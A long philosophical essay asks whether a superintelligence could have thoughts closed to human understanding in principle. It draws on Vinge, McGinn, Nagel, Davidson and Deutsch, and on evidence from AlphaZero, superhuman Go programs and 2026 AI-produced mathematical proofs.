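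Anyone could follow each individual step of this proof, and someone who lived for centuries and kept good notes could work through all of it, so it is out of reach only in practice. A thought is closed to humans in principle if no amount of time, paper or teaching would let someone with a present-day human brain understand it. This definition excludes changes to the brain because, if it allowed surgery, no thought would be closed to dogs either.

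### Goldfish, dogs and nine-year-olds

Vinge thought the barrier to understanding was more than the length of a thought. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side" of it. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) prints a 2008 interview in which he says that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He had earlier guessed on the Extropians list, among the posts by Finney and colleagues, that the change would be about as large as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)".

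Comparing our understanding of a superintelligence to an animal's understanding of us gives very different results depending on the animal. A chimpanzee in a zoo can tell when its keeper is angry and learn where he keeps the fruit. If a superintelligence were to us as the keeper is to the chimpanzee, we would understand quite a lot about it, though not its mathematics. A goldfish understands nothing about us, as far as anyone knows, and it has no language in which we could try to explain anything to it.

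The dog is the most useful of Vinge's animal examples here. If a thousand years of thinking would not give a dog a single human insight, its mind must have a limit that thinking faster would not raise. But we already knew that dogs have limits, and the example gives no reason to think that humans have one too, except that we are also animals.

The philosopher Colin McGinn developed that general consideration into a theory. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or understand that theory. He argues that minds are products of biology and vary as bodies do. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, but it presumably cannot grasp the concept of an electron. That is no reason to doubt that electrons exist. According to McGinn, nothing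 in the idea of reality guarantees that any particular animal, humans included, can grasp all of it.

McGinn also considers what it would be like to have a closed mind. David Hume thought that human ideas are copies of things we have perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about us, but that a creature could have a mind of this kind. It could never form the concept of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It might still watch iron rust, see that this needed explaining, and stay puzzled for ever. A closed mind can therefore know that a problem exists without being able to solve it. McGinn supposes that human children are often in this position, at least for a while.

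A problem can be complex without being closed to human understanding. In Closer to Truth's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery*, McGinn says that language "looks a lot more complicated than pain or seeing red" and takes a more complex brain. Yet we can understand how words combine into sentences, while he thinks we can't understand how brains produce pain. By this standard, a superintelligence whose plans were merely very intricate would not be beyond us in principle.

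Even if rats, monkeys and dogs fail because they have no language, a mind with language may still be unable to learn some things. The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a good case for this in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asks us to think of people with a permanent mental age of nine. They talk, count and argue, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, however well anyone teaches them. Other people might be as far beyond us as we are beyond them, and might conceive of things that we could not. Nagel thinks those things might exist even if there are no such people and nobody can conceive of them.

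Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, sets out the thesis Nagel was attacking, that "what there is must be possibly conceivable by us". "Us" covers anyone whose mental powers are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own. "Possibly" allows for learning, so snow counts as conceivable for someone who has never seen any, because she could be shown it. But if some treatment made her dramatically cleverer, she would no longer be one of "us", and her new ideas would not count as ideas we could have.

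Nagel's example depends heavily on the words "permanent mental age", and a mental age is just a score on a test. People with low scores often have trouble keeping several things in mind at once, which time and paper can help with. Nobody knows whether some of them could learn Maxwell's equations in a thousand years, so it isn't clear that they are unable to understand the equations even in principle. But Nagel claimed only that there might be things we could never conceive, and his example makes it hard to be confident that having a language removes every limit on what we can understand.

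### A candidate for closure

McGinn's candidate for something humans cannot understand is the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He is sure that this explanation exists. Life arose from lifeless matter through natural properties of that matter, and he thinks consciousness must likewise arise through some natural property of the brain. He argues that we will never know what the property is because we cannot find it in either of the two places we could look.

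You can tell by introspection that you're in pain, but McGinn thinks no amount of careful introspection would reveal how the pain depends on your brain. When we study the brain itself, we find cells, currents and chemicals. He argues that the concepts we invent to explain these physical observations will also be physical, and so will leave out the pain.

He also argues that we seem unable to understand a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences. Understanding the theory would seem to require understanding the experiences it explains, and we cannot grasp what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes, just as a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red.

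Critics reply that this proves less than McGinn wants. Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that he needs the true theory to be inaccessible to us in principle, but his arguments address only how hard it would be for us to grasp psychologically. In terms of the four grades, scientists might write down the correct theory, use it and check it, and still feel that it made no sense. Physicists are arguably in this position with quantum mechanics, since they calculate with it to many decimal places and still disagree about what it implies about the world. McGinn also argues from the claim that the mind consists of special-purpose modules with limited reach, but the philosopher Diana Pérez finds this reason inconclusive.

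McGinn himself gives the best example of why his view calls for caution. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that the true science of matter was forever beyond us because our ideas of matter are limited by what we can perceive. McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong. People invented concepts that went far beyond what they could perceive, and nobody in Locke's day could have said in advance what those concepts would be. A problem that has defeated everyone so far may be closed to us, or it may only need a concept that someone will think of next century, and both situations feel the same to the people who are stuck.

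Closure is therefore plausible as a general possibility but doubtful in McGinn's own example. Even if he is right about consciousness, this would support Vinge's view only a little. A superintelligence might also think about bridges, tax law and protein folding, and McGinn's argument gives no reason to think we couldn't follow it there. The explanation of consciousness might be closed to the superintelligence as well.

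### Is the human mind general enough?

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Robin Hanson doubted the assumption behind Vinge's comparison, that creatures can be ranked by intelligence and that each is baffled by any creature well above it. He thought this ignored most findings from the sciences of mind. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones, which can't. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they lack the ability to think abstractly, which humans have. He accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the best of the new minds, but saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us.

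Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, made a similar argument from computing. A *universal* computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and endless paper can follow any program's instructions, so people seem to be universal too. Sullivan thought a superintelligence would differ from us as a fast computer with a lot of memory differs from a slow one with very little, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He concluded that an open-minded human, given time and data, could understand anything a greater mind could.

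A person can carry out a program without understanding what it does. Someone who spent 68,000 years working out Deep Blue's next move with a pencil would get the move but have no idea why it was good. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the general point in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the man writes answers so good that people outside think he is fluent. Philosophers still argue about whether the room as a whole understands Chinese, but hardly anyone thinks the man does. A person working through a superintelligence's thoughts by hand would be in the same position as the man.

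David Deutsch, a physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, avoids this mistake in his version of the argument. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he holds that people are universal explainers as well as universal computers, and so can understand whatever can be understood. He was replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, he argued, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch thinks is no better than believing in the supernatural.

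Something can be beyond a creature's understanding without being supernatural. Electrons have a good explanation, but monkeys will never understand it. McGinn thinks we might be in the same situation with something else. Deutsch would reply that monkeys do not create explanations at all, whereas a mind that can create any explanation can in time create all of them. He and Hanson think there is one great step, from minds that cannot explain to minds that can, and that we have taken it. McGinn and Nagel disagree because they think there may be more steps.

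The idea that human understanding became universal in a single step has some merit, because a small change does sometimes make a system universal. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get bigger, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number, so no other numeral system could write more of them. Human beings also evolved to find food and get along with one another, yet they have worked out what happens inside stars. It would be odd if a mind that evolved only for such tasks could get that far and then reach a limit.

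I don't think this settles it, or at any rate it shouldn't settle it for someone in Nagel's frame of mind.

People have only explained things that people can explain, so our list of successes would look much the same whether or not some things were beyond human understanding. We can prove that positional numerals can represent every whole number because the whole numbers are a definite range. Nobody has defined the range of all possible explanations, so nobody can prove that the human mind covers it.

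Working memory may also limit what people can understand. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that adults can hold only about four items in mind at once. People can write the rest down, but they may need to keep many parts of an argument in mind at once to see how it fits together. They usually get around this by grouping several items into one, as a chess player sees a castled king where a beginner sees four or five pieces. If every idea can be grouped into few enough pieces for a person to hold in mind, Deutsch is probably right. Whether this is always possible is still an open question, which the theory of universal computers does not resolve.

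### Could we recognise a thought we cannot translate?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson raised a different doubt, about whether the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) he argued that having a set of concepts goes with having a language, so a completely alien set would belong to speakers whose language we could not translate at all. But our evidence that certain noises are a language comes from interpreting them. We work out the speakers' meanings and beliefs together, and we can do that only by assuming they are mostly right about things we can also observe. If every attempt at interpretation failed, we would have no reason to call the noises speech.

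Davidson considered a way round this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but no one can translate Plutonian into English. Then the Saturnians could assure us that the Plutonians have thoughts beyond our reach. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If a Saturnian told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had translated him correctly.

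The same worry would arise if slightly enhanced people tried to tell the rest of us about the thoughts of greatly enhanced ones.

Nagel answers that one of the nine-year-olds could reason, just as Davidson does, that no truth lies outside what nine-year-olds can conceive. He would be wrong, because Maxwell's equations would be true even if no one cleverer were around to know them. Edward finds this unconvincing as it stands. He thinks it explains why we naturally believe in truths beyond our grasp, but doesn't address the reasons philosophers have given for denying that there are any. He compares it to answering a determinist by explaining why people believe in free will. The objection is fair, but Davidson's side still has to explain what we have that the nine-year-olds lack, and why we lack nothing further.

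Edward's own example is a stronger objection to the idea that translation is enough. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players tell her that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and show her how on the board, but she can't follow, and she never will follow anything so complicated. She has all the concepts she needs, such as king, move and checkmate. If the loser had five legal replies at each of his three turns, there would be 125 lines of play. She might check them one at a time, confirm that each ended in mate, and still not see why the attack worked.

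So a superintelligence could put all its thoughts into English, and we might still not understand some of them. Edward uses this to defend Davidson, who denied only that there could be truths our language cannot state. Davidson could accept that some of the truths it can state are too hard for us to understand.

Vinge's argument requires only a partly untranslatable mind. A superintelligence might chat to us about the weather but also use a few hundred terms that nobody could explain to us. We would still recognise it as a speaker, just as a nine-year-old knows that two physicists are talking to each other. If it used those terms to build machines that worked, we would have good reason to think the terms meant something. Working machines alone would be weaker evidence, since a spider can build a working web without language.

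### Roden's argument against radical aliens

The philosopher David Roden also argues against closure, but on different grounds. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, takes Vinge's comparison to imply that we could no more understand a being from after the singularity than a rat could understand justice, number theory or public transport. He compares such a being to what Immanuel Kant called the thing-in-itself, which is reality as it is apart from how human minds must represent it. Roden objects that anyone who says human thought has limits in principle is assuming that it has a fixed form belonging to a fixed human nature, and he doubts that there is one.

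Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, turns this into an argument:

1. A *radical alien* would be a being that humans could not interpret under any conditions, however favourable.
2. For there to be such a being, the inability to interpret it would have to be part of the human essence, a property that nothing human could be without.
3. There are no such essences. A species is a population with a history, and its members need not share any defining property.
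4. So nothing is uninterpretable to humans in principle.

Philosophers dispute the third step. Michael Devitt, for example, argued in *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008) that a species does have an essence, which lies at least partly in the genetic make-up of its members. But the second step is more doubtful. If species have no essences, rats have none either, yet no rat will learn number theory. Humans can't hear a dog whistle pitched at 30 kilohertz because of how their ears are built, whether or not species have essences. A limit on thought could likewise come from how human brains are built. It would hold for every person with such a brain, which is all that McGinn's definition of closure requires.

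On Roden's account, posthumans no longer depend on the human network of people and machines. He concedes that their thinking might be so powerful or so strangely formatted that nobody without similar alterations could interpret it. He insists only that this would depend on how posthumans turned out. For instance, some might stop thinking in anything like sentences, while others might think both in sentences and in the new way, and could serve as "interfaces" between the first group and those who still think only in sentences.

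This is a reasonable hope, but the interpreters would understand the posthumans because their own minds had changed. An unaltered person would still have to rely on whatever the interpreters could put into words, and so would face the same problem Davidson raised with the Saturnians.

### Getting by without full understanding

We might manage fairly well without full understanding, as butterflies and cockroaches do around humans. Hal Finney, who uses this example in a post, writes that an insect has a sort of built-in model of the world, and that the fair question is whether this model predicts humans in the few terms it contains, such as "possible threat".

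The comparison is less comforting because insects' models evolved over millions of generations, as insects with worse models died. When people began spraying houses with DDT in the 1940s, houseflies' models didn't account for it. Resistant flies became common only because the others died. People can revise their beliefs within a lifetime, which is a great advantage over flies, but they would have no long history of living alongside superintelligences to learn from.

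Hanson argued that an individual may have a limit on the complexity he can handle, but humanity as a whole does not, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. Sullivan wrote on the Extropians list that he had heard no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, or even Microsoft Excel. He thought companies were already superintelligences of a kind, since they make things that no single mind can grasp.

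A group can understand something too large for any one member when the subject can be divided into parts that one person can follow, and when what the teams have to tell each other is also small enough to follow. The people who design an aircraft's wing need to know the engine's weight and thrust, but not how to cast a turbine blade. The thousand readers of the billion-step proof rely on this too. But dividing up the work doesn't supply a missing concept. A thousand nine-year-olds, each given one page of a relativity textbook, would not understand relativity as a group.

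Hanson's confidence in groups is therefore justified for ideas that are merely complicated, provided they can be divided into parts that individuals can understand. The designs we know of divide well partly because people made them in teams. Hanson suspected that the future would be much the same in this respect, and that the individuals in it might even be simpler than humans. Vinge expected minds that could merge and share thoughts far faster than speech allows. An aircraft company splits up a design because no employee could hold all of it in his head. A mind that could hold all of it would not need to split it up, and its designs might not divide into parts that a person could follow.

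## What today's superhuman systems show

Chess players have worked with programs stronger than themselves for about two decades, so they were among the first people to find out how much of a better player's thinking they could follow. The early programs were a poor test of this. Deep Blue judged positions by rules that people had written and won mainly through speed, which makes it closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to his strong kind. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, is a better test because it was given only the rules of chess, with no human games to study, and learned by playing against itself. Its play may therefore contain ideas that no human has had, and researchers can test whether people can learn them.

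### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network converts each position into long lists of numbers, and a search uses the network's judgements to explore possible lines of play. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector, v, which gives a weight to each number in a list. If z is the list for a particular position, the product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present there. To find concepts without deciding in advance what to look for, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector such that

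v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. (For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.) Many vectors can meet these conditions, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which sets most of the entries to zero and keeps the concept simple.

Many of the resulting vectors represented ideas that people already had, or fitted only a single position, so the researchers filtered them. They tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through its training. For this pupil, they picked a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the pupil on some of these positions and tested it on others. Pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much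 less, so the gains did not come merely from having a strong teacher. The teachability test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

To test whether a concept was new, they ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and checked which set allowed a better reconstruction of the vector. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games did, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both tests. The test of novelty is indirect because it compares positions that arise in games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that he rarely gets to play.

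The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move.

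| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes in that pattern imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

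In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to e3. This lures the pawn to h6, which weakens the defences of Black's king, though the detour seems to waste time. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but White would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

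Anyone who knows a little chess can follow that explanation, so humans can understand the idea once someone has pointed it out. But it explains only one puzzle, and the concept is whatever that puzzle has in common with the others in its group. The researchers described the concept in terms of exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, and warned that this description might not capture its full depth. The grandmasters seem to have learned at least part of the concept, though nobody has managed to put it into words.

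After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, the grandmasters may also have simply started looking for surprising moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think world-class players are less prone to it because they look for unobvious ideas all the time. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle the matter, but the study had none.

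The more serious limitation for Vinge's claim is that the researchers looked for concepts they could teach. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could learn, the filter may have removed them before anyone saw them. In its first version, the abstract of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) called AlphaZero's extra knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this for some of the concepts that passed the filter. The abstract of the journal version omits the phrase.

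### What Go players learned

The evidence from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, covers far more people. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous because the program estimated that a human would have played it about once in 10,000 times. The following year a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

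*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people got closer to superhuman play after AlphaGo's victory. It uses KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's preferred move would win 55 percent of the time and the human's move 52 percent, the human's move scores 97 out of 100. The professionals' scores hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

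The professionals also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in their records, and after 2016 this move came sooner than the earlier trend would suggest. Before superhuman programs, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.1 points lower.

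Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the professionals were only memorising the program's moves. About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves had also improved. By move 21, 99 percent of games no longer matched any recorded sequence, so players had none to follow from memory, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 rose as well. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line also improved.

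So memorised moves can't be the whole explanation. A player can still pick up a rule of thumb from a program, such as invading the corner early, and apply it successfully in new positions without knowing why it works. The scores show that professionals learned something general, but they don't measure how well the professionals understood it.

*Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies that make it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods came out. It then improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained much more than older ones. Shin and colleagues found that professionals serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did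 not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the army did. This suggests that players learned little from seeing AlphaGo win, and that they learned by consulting a program themselves.

Professional Go players have learned to enter the kind of position that programs handle well, but they still don't handle it nearly as well themselves. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on what happens elsewhere. When this dependence is high, a player cannot settle one fight without affecting several others. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this dependence stayed roughly level until about 2007, rose after 2008, when earlier and weaker programs were improving, and peaked in the years after AlphaGo. Professionals now leave almost as much unresolved as a strong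 engine does, but they make mistakes more often as unresolved fights accumulate, while the engines' error rate seems to stay low.

They are also still far behind in results. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Much of the program's advantage comes from examining many more positions than a person can, so the gap does not show that it has thoughts no human could follow.

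### Proofs that a computer has checked

Go players can happily win with a move they don't fully understand. Mathematicians want a proof to establish that a theorem is true and to let other people see why. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs that seem to establish theorems without helping anyone see why they are true.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. A typical result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released short summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. The reasoning that current language models write out is mostly readable, at least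 by specialists, but it can omit or misdescribe what led to the answer.

Many of the proofs also come in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. These versions cover about 42 percent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People have to check the rest for mistakes, and they soon found some. OpenAI made the first withdrawals less than 24 hours after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica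 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Mathematicians also complained that they could not read some of the papers. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Bad writing is a more ordinary explanation for this than ideas too deep for human readers. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, and people edited a paper on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, to make it readable.

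A mathematician can already use an AI's result without understanding it. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major unsolved problem in geometry, would spare Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, several technical complications in his work. But he told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, even weeks later. Two Russian summaries of the newspaper's report, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) and Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), include his remarks. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, holds that mathematicians need to know both what is true and why. Others are glad to have the answer. Marcus du Sautoy said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing.

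A proof that has passed a computer's check can still mislead the people who try to understand it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, with a written paper and a computer-checked Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says that its models may have found two proofs. Mathematicians had been working through the paper because they believed a computer had checked the proof in it, but the computer had apparently checked a different one.

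The most striking case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a precise claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to make sure that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools matched the statement to the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and other programs checked the proof again. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib had certified both the statement and the proof.

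James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was delighted that the problem was solved but pointed out that no human fully understood the proof yet. Alpöge didn't either, though he had chosen the general approach. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not an expert in the parts it had worked out. His account of those parts relied on a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

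People could therefore use and check the proof before anyone could follow it. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they no longer need to assume it. Other benefits depend on understanding the proof as well as knowing that it is correct. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

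The proof's length is one obvious obstacle, as it was for the imaginary proof with a billion steps. But proofs in Lean are usually much longer than the same proofs written for people, because they spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls the ratio between the two lengths the *de Bruijn factor*. Nobody knows the factor for the Riemann proof, because nobody has written the human version. That version might fill a long book or a whole shelf, depending on how much of the 17 million lines is routine.

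There are some reasons to expect people to understand the proof in time. It extends a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem, and Caraiani calls it in many ways a victory for human mathematics, since it rests on structures that people built. Mathematicians have also caught up with AI results before. Anthropic describes how, when Claude produced new results about the Riemann zeta function in August, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to understand it and how it related to earlier research. A few weeks is also a short time to understand a major proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until about 2006 to work through it.

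If mathematicians write out a readable version and still can't see why the argument works, that would be stronger evidence of a limit. No journal had published such a version by December 2026, so they had not yet had the chance to study one.

### Would anyone recognise an idea beyond us?

None of these systems has been shown to be better in kind than humans, as humans are to Vinge's dog. Showing that would require finding a thought that people could not understand even in principle, however long they studied it. These cases don't establish such a limit, because the grandmasters had only a few dozen puzzles and mathematicians had had the Riemann proof for only a few weeks.

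The successes don't show that there is no such gap, either. One of Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine could learn a lot from a physicist, such as why ships float and why the Moon has phases. If the physicist taught only lessons that had gone well with other pupils, this person would pass most of the tests, and an observer might conclude that he could learn all of physics. The AlphaZero experiment selected its lessons in a similar way. The Go studies did not, but they measured how much professionals improved, not how much of the programs' knowledge remained out of reach.

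Every idea in the Riemann proof can be translated into human terms. People designed Lean, and a Lean file can introduce a new concept only by defining it in terms of earlier ones, down to a few basic notions that people chose. A patient mathematician could therefore trace anything in those 17 million lines back to those notions. The proof might still be beyond human readers, just as the four-move checkmate was beyond the child who knew all the rules.

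In chess, Go and formal mathematics, unlike most subjects, someone who can't understand a move or a proof can still find out whether it is good by playing the game to the end or running a proof checker. If a system had an idea no human could understand about how to run an economy, a trial might take decades and people would argue about the result, so for a long time they would have little way to tell the idea from nonsense. Mathematicians can at least ask for a machine-checkable version in Lean. Even so, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said, according to Infobae, that he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

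## Is there a fixed threshold or a moving horizon?

Vinge described the limit of human foresight as an opaque wall, which implies that the limit is fixed. Other writers have thought that foresight fades gradually with distance, or that the limit moves ahead as people approach it. Forecasts could help distinguish these views, for example if people made predictions every year from 2030 to 2050 and scored them afterwards.

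- If there is a *wall* at 2045, a forecast for 2046 will be worthless even if someone makes it in 2044, while forecasts for 2044 will be as good as usual.
- If there is a *fog*, forecasts will get a little worse with each extra year they look ahead, as weather forecasts get worse with each extra day, and no year will bring a sudden drop.
- If there is a *receding horizon*, forecasters will always see about the same distance, say ten years, so 2046 will be dark in 2030 and clear by 2040.

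A fog can also recede, since someone walking through one always sees about the same distance ahead.

### The argument of 1998

Robin Hanson saw no sharp limit to what we can foresee. In his comments on Vinge, he wrote that our vision just fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", and he begged Vinge to disavow the idea of a wall. He pointed out that Vinge had used present-day concepts of mind to work out how strange future minds might be, so those concepts evidently apply to some of what lies beyond the wall.

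In a partial concession to Hanson, Vinge replied that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhumans increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of such a creature might be no deeper than a human being, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because the rest of its mind would be sorting through vast amounts of information outside its awareness. People could presumably talk with it, but it might be as unable as a person is to say where its best ideas came from.

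Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon belongs to an observer, has many possible points of entry and is never quite where you are. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of modern civilisation and a future full of smarter machines would look about as confusing to them as the present did. This seems too quick, because someone who can't explain why the price of oil rose last month could learn a good deal about it from an economist, whereas Vinge's goldfish could learn nothing.

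Michael Lorrey took the idea furthest, in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues. He thought of the singularity as the horizon of any person's view of the future. As people become more intelligent, they see further, but they still call themselves human and call whatever lies ahead "superhuman". On this view, the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" and no one will ever reach it. He expected people at different levels to live side by side without understanding one another, as if separated by a generation gap based on the version number of their operating systems.

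Lorrey's evidence was that the internet was already superhumanly incomprehensible to some people, whom he called savages. Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer, replied that this was undoubtedly why they referred to its users in such awestruck terms as "geek" and "nerd". Lorrey's example is insulting and weak. People who grow up without electricity can learn to use a phone, and their children can learn to program one, so they are like Mark Twain rather than the goldfish.

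His argument also needs the observer's foresight to improve fast enough to offset the acceleration of change. He said it would, but gave no reason. If the world changed four times as fast and people could foresee only twice as much change, their horizon would be half as many years away.

Vinge replied on 19 September, agreeing that a person who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon, and that the word usefully implies that change goes on. One of his two reasons for keeping "singularity" was the size of the change. "Horizon" sounded to him like earlier technological horizons, which the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with. He expected this change to be different in quality, even if augmented people coped with it easily.

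Vinge's other reason was that a horizon implies a traveller who stays the same person while approaching it. He doubted that anyone would stay the same through a large or fast enough change, which he compared to an embryo's growth into a child. He also pointed to the distributed computer systems that engineers were designing, in which processes start, split and disappear all the time. If some of those processes had human or greater abilities, he thought, the idea of a lasting self would become very strange, and he found it hard to describe the outcome as "us" moving along to better things.

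Vinge conceded that the limit depends on the observer, but not that this makes it harmless. Lorrey's horizon recedes only for someone who advances, and Vinge raised the possibility that no one who starts advancing would still exist by the end.

### Black holes and steep curves

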